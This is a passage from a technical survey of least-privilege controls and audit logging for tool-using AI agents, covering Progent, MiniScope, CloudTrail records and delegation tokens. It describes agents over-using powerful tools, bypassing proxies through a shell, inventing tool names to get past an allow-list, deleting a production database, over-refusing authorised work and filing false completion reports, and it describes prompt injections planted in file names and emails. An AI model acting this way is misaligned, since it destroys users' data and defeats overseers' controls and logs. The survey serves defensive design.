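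An agent can also have a low over-privilege rate because it leaves tasks unfinished. Claude completed only 19.9% of the scenarios without help, because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That may be the right behaviour when production data is at stake, although it leaves the user to finish the job. Llama often called tools that didn't exist, which ended the run. This may help explain why its over-privilege rate was 12.9% here and 55.9% in the original study.

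The labels probably performed close to the best that such information allows, since their costs separated standard tools from risk tools perfectly in every scenario. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers in a smaller test, most of the benefit remained. But a model that follows a slightly wrong label may also follow a deliberately false one. A malicious server could label its deletion tool as harmless, so the labels must come from a source that neither the server nor the text an agent reads can alter. Google's read-only labels are safer in this respect.

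### What tests of newer models add

Labs have since released stronger models than any in these two studies. The FORTIS benchmark tests whether ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, pick the narrowest sufficient skill and then stay within it. It found substantial over-privilege, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), so the problem is not limited to the models in ToolPrivBench. However, the two benchmarks measure different enough things that comparing their results can't show whether the rate is falling.

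A model may also refuse too much, which makes it safer for the files but of little use to the developer. *SudoBench* (2026) sets agents to work in a fictional consulting firm with a fixed list of who may access what. Its results support using a program instead of the model for any refusal that a program can check. They also show that models still fail on requests they are authorised to carry out.

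Simulation limits all these benchmarks to some degree. The ToolPrivBench studies use short tasks with scripted errors, and Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition once with one order of tools. Neither shows how often an agent with real credentials chooses an unnecessarily powerful tool, but both show that a model can do so without an attacker's involvement. An operator therefore needs a limit that doesn't depend on the model's choice.

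### How Progent checks each call

Progent is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies rules to every call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed the rules to cover a tool's arguments as well as its name. In a simplified notation, the rules for the clean-up might begin like this:

```text
allow list_files   when bucket == "build-temp"
allow delete_file  when bucket == "build-temp"
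```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Rules can also forbid calls, and these rules override those that allow them. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns an explanation so that the agent can continue another way.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. The process runs as follows:

1. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no text from outside, and writes the first policy.
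2. Progent checks each tool call against the current policy.
3. After a call, the model decides whether the policy may need to change. At this stage it doesn't see the call's result, which could contain an attacker's instructions.
4. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't.
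6. If it does not, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that a policy *P* allows. Progent accepts a new policy *P*′ without approval only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

After the agent has listed the files, the model might replace the general deletion rule with one that names build-0114.zip and the other old builds. The new rule allows fewer calls, so Progent applies it at once. If instead a file's name contains a hidden instruction and the model proposes allowing deletion in customer-backups, the solver finds that the change would allow a previously forbidden call. The policy then stays as it was unless someone approves the change.

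Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents with simulated bank, messaging, travel and office accounts. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, with at most a marginal loss for some models. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools without considering their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work.

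In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Since no user was asked to confirm expansions, the 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. The researchers also tested AgentDojo with the first policy and no updates, and attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases. None succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed this reviewer would always reject a malicious recipient.

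If Progent runs as a proxy in front of protocol servers, it can't check tools built into a coding agent, such as a shell, so the agent could still call the cloud directly. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions.

Automatically approving narrower policies can't expand access, but text from an attacker could cause the model to remove a permission that the task still needs, causing the task to fail.

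### How MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already publish instead of model-written rules. For each service, it records which operations each scope allows. If every operation under one scope also appears under another, it places the smaller scope below the larger in a hierarchy. It compares scopes only by what they permit, because their names can be misleading.

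Before it acts, the agent submits a plan of the tool calls it expects to make. MiniScope then chooses the set of scopes with the lowest total cost that covers every call. If *x*ₛ is 1 when it chooses scope *s* and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is:

minimise Σ *cost*(*s*) · *x*ₛ, with at least one chosen scope for every call in the plan

By default, a scope's cost is the number of operations it allows. Suppose the storage server offers one scope for all four operations, two for reading and writing, and four for single operations. The clean-up's plan contains `list_files` and `delete_file`:

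| Scopes that cover the plan | Operations allowed by each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| `files:all` | 4 | 4 |
| `files:read` and `files:write` | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| `files:list` and `files:delete` | 1 and 1 | 2 |

MiniScope would select the last row. The calculation is harder for real services because their scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for instance, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

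If the agent needs a scope it doesn't yet have, the user can grant it once, for the session or permanently, or refuse. Like a credential broker, MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent, and it forwards only calls that the approved scopes cover. If the agent reads an email containing an instruction to delete the message after replying, and adds that step to its plan, it needs permission to delete mail. The user then sees an unexpected request and can refuse it.

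Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared its solver with language models that chose the permissions themselves. Proprietary models found the smallest set of permissions in 70% to 83% of cases, and open-weight models in 20% to 34%. Using the solver, they also found six real connectors with more access than they needed. MiniScope increased running time by 1% to 7%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of interactions needed confirmation, depending on the type of user.

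The evaluation in the December 2025 version covered permissions, delay and user effort, but not how many tasks users or agents would abandon after a refusal. MiniScope's guarantee is also only as precise as the service's scopes. It depends on the agent's plan too, because the solver finds the smallest permissions for the calls in the plan, even if the task didn't require those calls.

### Limits by step, by time and by server

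AgenTRIM changes which tools an agent can use as a task proceeds. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), it first reconstructs and verifies each tool's interface, then filters the tools and validates calls at every step. For the clean-up, such a filter could offer `list_files` first and add `delete_file` only once the agent had found the old builds. During the first step, an attacker would have no deletion tool to use.

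Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose to limit access by time. An agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more within an envelope that its owner has set. Each loan expires, and more powerful permissions have shorter limits:

*longest loan* = 60 minutes ÷ *weight*

Holding read or write access uses up a budget that slowly refills. With the proposal's illustrative weights of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, an agent could hold read access for an hour and write access for 20 minutes. The agent sees how much budget each permission uses and can save some by returning a permission early. Repeated requests use more of the budget, and when it runs out, the agent loses all permissions above its baseline.

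A fixed ceiling forbids some combinations of access, whatever the agent's budget. In the main example, one session may not combine text from strangers, sensitive data and a way to send data out. In an illustrative simulation, an agent misled by a public bug report borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The ceiling stops it from publishing their contents. This restriction continues after the agent loses access to the repositories, because their text may still be in its conversation.

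The proposal has not been tested with real agents. It leaves open whether an agent would change its plans if it could see the costs, though the experiment with privilege labels suggests that some would. But those labels were fixed and agents faced no penalty for ignoring them, so a budget with real consequences might work differently. The proposal also limits how long an agent has access, but an agent can copy a file or delete a bucket's contents in seconds.

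*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) addresses the earlier decision of which protocol servers an agent may use at all. A server publishes a signed document that states its identity and the sensitivity of the data it is cleared to handle. The host checks the signature against a list of trusted keys. The host also keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server and refuses calls to any other tool before the request leaves the machine. For example, an agent could search a mailbox and write drafts but could not use a deletion tool that the server added later.

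Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the system. In its tests, a language model invented 27,025 different tool names to get past the list, and the host refused them all. The check requires an exact match, so this result shows that the comparison works, but not that an operator will choose the right tools. A server could also keep a permitted tool's name and change what the tool does. Servers must also publish the signed document, and Google's Gmail server doesn't, so Enclawed relies on its own signed extension there.

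### Nobody knows in advance exactly what a task needs

All these systems depend on someone or something to predict what the agent will have to do. Even a correct prediction is limited by the level at which the system can express it:

| Limit for the clean-up | Pairs left | Worst mistake still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A list with only `list_files` and `delete_file` | 6 | Deleting customer backups |
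| MiniScope with `files:list` and `files:delete` | 6 | Deleting customer backups |
| Progent with the bucket's name in both rules | 2 | Deleting this morning's builds |
| Progent with the old builds' names as well | 2, with deletion limited to the named files | Deleting a build that someone listed by mistake |

The policy in the last row is the safest, but nobody can write it until the agent has listed the files. Even then, a file's age may not be enough to decide whether to delete it. The team might still need an old build for a customer, and the only record of this might be a note in the bucket. An agent that can't read files would either miss the note or have to ask for more access. But if the policy allowed reading from the start, the agent would have a permission it didn't use in most clean-ups.

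Sometimes no single permission is the smallest that will do. Suppose a task requires listing and deleting in build-temp. One permission also allows reading there, while another also allows listing in app-assets. Both are sufficient, but neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes such a case in the permissions for Microsoft's services, where Microsoft's own scale of privilege rates both options the same. MiniScope's cost rule would pick one whenever their costs differed, but allowing fewer operations doesn't prove that a permission is less dangerous. ToolPrivBench excludes scenarios where the difference in privilege is unclear, so its results cover only the easier choices.

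An error in the prediction either blocks legitimate work or leaves access that an attacker or a mistaken agent can use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents, since counting only prevented attacks would give a perfect score to a system that refused every call.

### Approval by a person

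A person who approves an agent's calls can consider things that no rule mentions, such as a customer who still needs an old build. Zhu and colleagues describe four approval arrangements in current products. Some products ask the user before every call, some ask only before risky calls, and others ask once, when the user connects a service. Agents that developers build themselves may never ask.

Frequent prompts give the user the most chances to stop a mistake, but they risk consent fatigue. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that a harmful request will usually arrive among many harmless ones. The perfect result for human review in the Progent tests assumed an attentive expert, so it should not be taken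 as typical.

The number of approval prompts depends on what triggers them. In the same tests, only 6% of policy updates expanded access and so needed approval. For the clean-up, an agent that asked before every call would show a prompt for each file, but the developer could instead approve one list of old builds. That prompt should show the bucket and file names from the call itself, since an agent under an attacker's influence might describe the request misleadingly. Step-up authorisation also prompts the developer only when an agent needs more access, but its consent page lists scopes, which rarely identify the files the agent will delete.

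Approval doesn't suit an overnight job. If the agent needs another permission at three in the morning, it has to wait or do without.

### Fixed rules and rules written by a model

A fixed rule works at any hour and gives the same result no matter how persuasive the text an agent has read. The company can test it before use and inspect it after a failure. But, like a role chosen in advance, it has to cover every task the agent may receive, so it tends to be broad.

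Fixed rules are therefore best at preventing actions that no ordinary task requires. The company could forbid its agents to delete anything in customer-backups, whatever the request. In Progent, such a rule takes priority over rules the model writes, so neither a bad policy nor a mistaken approval of an expansion can override it.

A model-written policy can be much narrower because it starts from the request, but it can also be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. For example, "Delete the old builds" doesn't specify an age, so the model has to choose one. Parkinson and colleagues describe a benchmark, AuthBench, that asks models to write the smallest set of permissions for a task. Zhu and colleagues' comparison suggests that these permission sets need checking, since even the proprietary models often failed to find the smallest one.

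Progent's check prevents later policies from allowing more without approval, but it doesn't ensure that the model's first policy is correct. If that policy allows deletion in every bucket, the solver won't flag it. A person could review it at the start, while the developer is still present and knows what they meant.

For most work with infrastructure, combining the three approaches looks better than using any one alone. A fixed rule would protect the customer backups, a model would write a narrower policy for the clean-up, and the developer would then approve the list of files and any later expansion. The server could also turn the policy into a session policy, so that the cloud platform would enforce the bucket limit even if the agent bypassed the server with the same credentials.

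This combination takes more work to build, and the evidence for it comes from simulated tasks. It may not be worthwhile for an agent that only reads public data. If an agent can delete production files, the developer could still approve deleting the wrong build, and every check would pass. A delay before permanent deletion, like the 48 hours Railway introduced after the PocketOS incident, would leave time to recover the build.

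## What must be logged to trace an action to an agent and a person?

A recovery window helps only if somebody can find out what went missing and why. Suppose build-0114.zip disappears from build-temp, and a customer turns out to need it. The developer remembers asking an agent to delete old builds, but not approving that one. An investigator then has six questions, and no single component can answer them all:

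| Question | Component that can record the answer | Is it in the cloud platform's record of the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Which person was the agent working for? | Host, login service, and the platform if the person's identity reaches it | Only if the role or session name identifies them |
| Which agent and session? | Host | No |
| Which server and tool? | Host and protocol server | Sometimes the server, but not the tool |
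| Which action and resource? | Protocol server and platform | Yes |
| Under what permission? | Login service for scopes, platform for roles | The role only |
| Who approved it? | Host for the tool call, login service for the connection | No |

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish three things that "agent" can refer to, which are the model, the configured agent with its system prompt and tools, and the running process. Thousands of processes can share one configuration, so an agent's name doesn't identify the run that deleted a file. A process number identifies the run but not the instructions it started with. The host therefore needs to log the model version, the configuration and an identifier for the run. It can't get that identifier from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which no longer has its own sessions.

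### AWS's record of a deletion

CloudTrail is the AWS service that logs requests to the platform. AWS gives a sample record of a file being read through its managed server. Adapted to the clean-up, with some fields left out and the bucket and file names added, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/DeveloperRole/developer-session",
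    "invokedBy": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  },
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "DeleteObject",
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "build-temp",
    "key": "build-0114.zip"
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
  "userAgent": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
  "managementEvent": false,
  "eventCategory": "Data"
}
```

- `userIdentity` contains the role, DeveloperRole, and the session name, developer-session. If ten developers share the role and use the same session name, the record doesn't show which of them it was.
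- `invokedBy` shows that the request came through the AWS MCP Server.
- `eventSource`, `eventName` and `requestParameters` identify the storage service, the deletion and the file.
- `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` would normally identify the caller's network address and software. Here both contain the server's name, so this record doesn't show which laptop or coding agent sent the request.
- `managementEvent` and `eventCategory` classify the request as a data event.

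The record doesn't include the model, the developer's instruction or any approval. It includes the role but not the policy statement that allowed the deletion, so the investigator has to find out which policies applied at the time.

AWS says that calls made through its MCP servers count as data events, which CloudTrail captures only if the customer has enabled data event logging. A company that enables it only after losing a build can't recover a record of the earlier calls.

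Even when logging is enabled, the absence of `invokedBy` doesn't prove that a person acted. An agent that deletes the file from a shell leaves a record without the server's name, although AWS says customers can query these logs "to find all AI-driven actions".

### The record of the tool call

The AWS MCP Server also records the tool call itself in an entry called `CallTool`. According to AWS, this entry contains the tool's name, an exact copy of the request's parameters, the response, a session identifier and how long the call took. It also has an address field, which may help the investigator find the machine that the deletion record leaves out.

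The investigator still has to match the two records. AWS's sample records share no obvious identifier, so the match depends on the role, the time and the file name. One tool call can also lead to many platform requests. If the agent used `run_script` to delete 300 builds, there could be one `CallTool` record and 300 deletion records. CloudTrail doesn't store records in order, so the investigator has to sort them by time.

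CloudTrail drops the prefix that clients put before tool names, so a search for `aws___retrieve_skill` misses a record that contains `retrieve_skill`. Logging also differs between AWS's servers. In AWS's sample record for the SageMaker Unified Studio server, the tool call is a management event and asterisks replace part of the result.

If the developer connected through OAuth, CloudTrail has two further kinds of record. `AuthorizeOAuth2Access` shows who approved the connection, for which client and with which redirect address. `CreateOAuth2Token` shows when AWS issued a token. To trace a deletion back to the approval, the investigator would:

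1. take the sign-in session identifier that AWS attaches to calls made with OAuth tokens;
2. find the `CreateOAuth2Token` record with the same identifier;
3. use the client identifier in that record to find the matching `AuthorizeOAuth2Access` record.

The third step is necessary because AWS's sample approval records don't contain the session identifier, although its logging guide says they do. The approval also covers the whole connection, so the developer may have clicked "Allow" hours before the agent chose a file to delete. A token record can include the method that produced the token, and AWS's fuller sample shows `refresh_token`, which means the client renewed its access without anyone signing in again.

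### Self-managed servers on AWS

When a company runs its own protocol server, AWS doesn't add the server's name to the deletion record. The server can attach session tags when it assumes a role, but they appear in the record of the `AssumeRole` request, under `requestParameters.principalTags`. To connect the tags to the deletion, an investigator has to take the session name from that record and search for it in later ones.

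This works only if the session names are distinct. AWS's sample code always uses `mcp-server-session`. If a server copied that line and served the developer and the designer at the same time, both people's requests would have the same session name. Including a task number in the name would avoid this, and a source identity could record the person.

A local server that directly uses the developer's saved credentials makes no `AssumeRole` request of its own, so it adds no tags. Its deletions look the same in CloudTrail as commands the developer typed.

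### Google Cloud and Atlassian

Google Cloud writes separate audit logs for each service's protocol server. The entries for BigQuery's server, for example, have the service name `bigquery.googleapis.com/mcp`, so an administrator can filter for agents' calls without relying on session names.

These logs are also off by default, because they can be very large. An administrator has to enable the `DATA_READ` type of Data Access log for Google Cloud's MCP servers, listed as `mcp.googleapis.com` in the access settings, and may have to pay for the extra storage. Google categorises a log entry by the permission a method requires, not by what the tool does, so a call to a deletion tool probably appears in the MCP log as a data read. To confirm that the deletion happened, the investigator would also need the storage service's own Data Access log, which has to be enabled separately.

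| | AWS-managed server | Self-managed server on AWS | Google Cloud's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to find agents' calls | `invokedBy` field | Session tags in the `AssumeRole` record | Service name ending in `/mcp` |
| What the company must do first | Enable data events | Add tags and distinct session names, and enable data events for file deletions | Enable Data Access logs |

Other services can have the opposite gap. According to a feature request in Atlassian's *Enhance Audit Logs*, administrators could see which tools users had invoked through an MCP client but not the OAuth connections, so they couldn't list the people who had connected an agent but not yet used it.

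### Why records from different components need a common identifier

The platform's log omits the person when the protocol server uses a shared service account, and it can omit the server when the server forwards a token. In either case, the server's own log would have to record the missing party.

Changes of scope cause a similar problem even when everyone has a separate token. Model Context Protocol recommends that servers log each step-up with the scopes requested, the scopes granted and a correlation ID, an identifier shared by all the records of one operation. Suppose the developer runs two agents, and both ask for `files:write` within a minute. The relevant records for one of them might be:

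| Time | Component | Record | Correlation ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01:10 | Storage server | Refused `delete_file`, needs `files:write` | c-81 |
| 14:01:25 | Login service | Developer granted `files:write` | c-81 |
| 14:01:27 | Storage server | Deleted build-0114.zip | c-81 |

Without the last column, the investigator can't be sure which agent's request the developer approved. Broad scopes make this worse. If the agent had held a scope for all storage operations from the start, there would have been no step-up to record, and its token would look the same whether it was listing files or deleting them.

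MCP now has three standard metadata fields for such identifiers, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, whose formats come from existing web standards. `traceparent` contains an identifier for the whole operation. If the host creates this identifier and every later component passes it on, monitoring software can display the tool call and everything it triggered as one tree (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Several development kits already passed on such identifiers, but the field names had to be standardised because a kit that wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would have broken the link between components.

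These fields are more useful for tracing honest mistakes than attacks. The client writes the identifier, so a malicious client can invent one or copy another user's. The trace also ends at the first component that doesn't pass the identifier on.

The July 2026 revision also affects where servers should log. The Agentic AI Foundation lists MCP's feature for sending log messages from server to client as proposed for deprecation, and recommends using a process's error stream or OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, instead. The log messages were never a sound audit trail because the client could discard them.

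### Tokens that record who acted for whom

A correlation ID links records but doesn't prove who authorised the operation. Suppose the developer's coding agent hands the clean-up to a second agent inside the company, and that second agent calls the storage server. The server needs evidence that the second agent is acting for the first, and that the first is acting for the developer.

The `act` field from token exchange, which names the party acting for the person, provides part of this evidence. These fields can be nested, so a token can list a chain of actors. However, login services can leave the field out. *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026) notes that the field's definition applies only to token exchange. The standard for readable access tokens doesn't specify how to carry or check the field. The profile is a draft intended to give the field one meaning across OAuth.

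Transaction tokens go further by keeping the same facts attached to a request as it passes through a company's systems. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, define them as signed tokens that last minutes or less. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adds fields for agents. For the clean-up, the process would run as follows:

1. The coding agent calls the company's gateway with an access token for the developer. The token's `act` field names the coding agent.
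2. The gateway sends the access token to a transaction token service, which checks it and issues a transaction token with a unique transaction number.
3. The gateway passes the request and the new token to the clean-up agent.
4. Before calling the storage server, the clean-up agent asks the service for a replacement. The service keeps the developer, the coding agent and the transaction number, and adds the clean-up agent.
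5. The storage server checks the signature and can log the contents.

The main fields of the replacement token would be:

```json
{
  "txn": "c2dc3992",
  "sub": "developer",
  "scope": "files:delete",
  "req_wl": "gateway,cleanup-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "current_actor": "cleanup-agent",
    "originator": "coding-agent",
    "chain_metadata": { "hop_count": 2 }
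  }
}
```

The `txn` value is a correlation ID that an agent can't alter without breaking the signature. The `scope` can only stay the same or shrink at each replacement. A company can add a fingerprint of the agent's system prompt and the model's name, which would help identify which agent acted.

The draft also shows why `act` needs a common meaning. In token exchange, the outermost `act` field names the party acting now. In Raut's tokens, it always names the agent that obtained the original access token. An investigator who applied the token exchange meaning to Raut's tokens would blame the coding agent for the clean-up agent's deletion.

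The record can also be out of date. An agent should request a new token before it calls another service, but the draft requires this only where the company's rules depend on the number of hops or the agents' assurance levels. If the clean-up agent passed on the old token, the storage server would log the coding agent as the current actor.

Transaction tokens work inside one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules. AWS wouldn't receive the example token, because the storage server calls AWS with AWS credentials. The server could put the transaction number in the session name when it assumes a role, and CloudTrail would then record the number.

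### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes a token that agents can extend themselves, without contacting a central service each time. AIP stands for Agent Identity Protocol. In its chained form, the token consists of signed blocks:

- The authority block states who started the task, which tools the chain may use, how much it may spend, how many times agents may delegate and when the token expires.
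- Each delegation block names the agent that delegates and the one that receives the task. It can narrow the permissions but not widen them, and it must give a reason.
- An optional completion block contains a fingerprint of the result, the cost and the agent's report of whether it finished.

For the clean-up, the authority block might allow listing and deleting, and the coding agent could give the second agent permission only to delete. The second agent would send the token in an HTTP header with its tool call, and the storage server would check every signature and limit. A log of the finished token would show the whole chain of delegation.

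In 100 calls to an MCP server on the same machine, Prakash found that AIP's simpler one-hop form added an average of 0.22 milliseconds to a call that took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in which one agent delegated to another, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. Each delegation block added 340 to 380 bytes. Checking signatures is therefore unlikely to slow an agent noticeably, although the tests did not cover network delays between data centres or sustained load.

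AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a test with 100 attempts in each of six categories. Ordinary signed tokens missed the attacks in two categories, those with too many delegations and those with an empty reason. AIP has rules against both and ordinary tokens don't, so the test shows that the code enforces its rules, but not that the reasons are useful. A delegation block with the reason "maintenance", or with a false reason, would pass.

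The completion block has the same weakness. The agent that did the work signs it, so the signature proves who made the report but not that the report is true. The agent that delegated the task, or an outside auditor, can add a second signature after checking the result, but AIP doesn't require this.

OAuth token exchange can record the original chain in the `act` field, which Prakash overlooks in arguing that it leaves no such record. The stronger objection to OAuth is that login services can omit the field. AIP has a comparable gap in practice, because the chain can appear in a protocol server's log only if that server supports AIP.

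None of the newer proposals is a finished standard:

| Method | What a log gains | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| `act` field | The party acting for the person | Part of the published token exchange standard; the wider *OAuth Actor Profile* is a draft whose March 2026 version was due to expire on 2 October |
| Transaction tokens | The person and one signed transaction number | Tulshibagwale and colleagues' draft has consensus in the IETF's OAuth working group, which planned to submit it for final review in December 2026 |
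| Transaction tokens for agents | The original agent, the current agent and the number of hops | Raut's individual draft, whose May 2026 version was due to expire on 23 November |
| AIP | A signed chain of limits and reasons, with an optional result | Prakash's research proposal, with open-source code but no production deployment |

A request that crosses from one company to another needs a further agreement between their login services. The IETF's draft on identity chaining across domains had final approval by June 2026 and was waiting for publication, according to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026).

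### What logs can't do

Even a complete chain of signed records doesn't stop a deletion. The `CallTool` record includes the response and the call's duration, so AWS can complete it only after the tool has finished. AWS recommends alarms for deletions and permission changes. An alarm could have alerted PocketOS quickly, but its agent deleted the database in nine seconds. Alarms are more useful when an agent deletes files over several hours and an administrator can block its session partway through.

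Somebody also has to read the logs or write rules that flag unusual entries. The team would soon ignore an alarm on every deletion, because a normal clean-up would set it off repeatedly. Limiting the alarm to deletions in customer-backups would make it rare enough to deserve attention.

Detailed logs create a second copy of sensitive data. If the agent opens a file in customer-backups through the AWS MCP Server, the exact copy of the request and response that CloudTrail keeps could include customers' records. Anyone who can read the logs could then see data that their own role doesn't let them open. Identifiers can also reveal information. The session identifier in AWS's sample contains a string that decodes to an account number and the name "developer". The `baggage` field can carry details about a user to every service in the chain, including one run by another company.

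Masking the results, as the SageMaker server does, protects the data but removes evidence. A company could instead store a hash of each result. An investigator could use it to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but not to reconstruct a lost one. The tool, bucket, file name and outcome are enough to trace the deletion in the clean-up, so the log doesn't need the file's contents. The agent's role should not include access to the logs, or the agent could read or delete the record of its own actions.

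The hardest facts to preserve are the instruction and the approval, which only the host has. Its conversation log can show whether the developer named the file or the agent found an instruction in a document. But the log may be on a laptop outside the company's control, and it can contain private messages or keys that users pasted into the chat. The host should also save the exact tool call it displayed for approval and the person's answer. If the developer had chosen "Always Allow", the log should show that a standing setting approved the deletion, because nobody looked at that file.

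Even a log of the full conversation may not explain the agent's choice. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so an investigator who replays the conversation may see the agent keep build-0114.zip this time.
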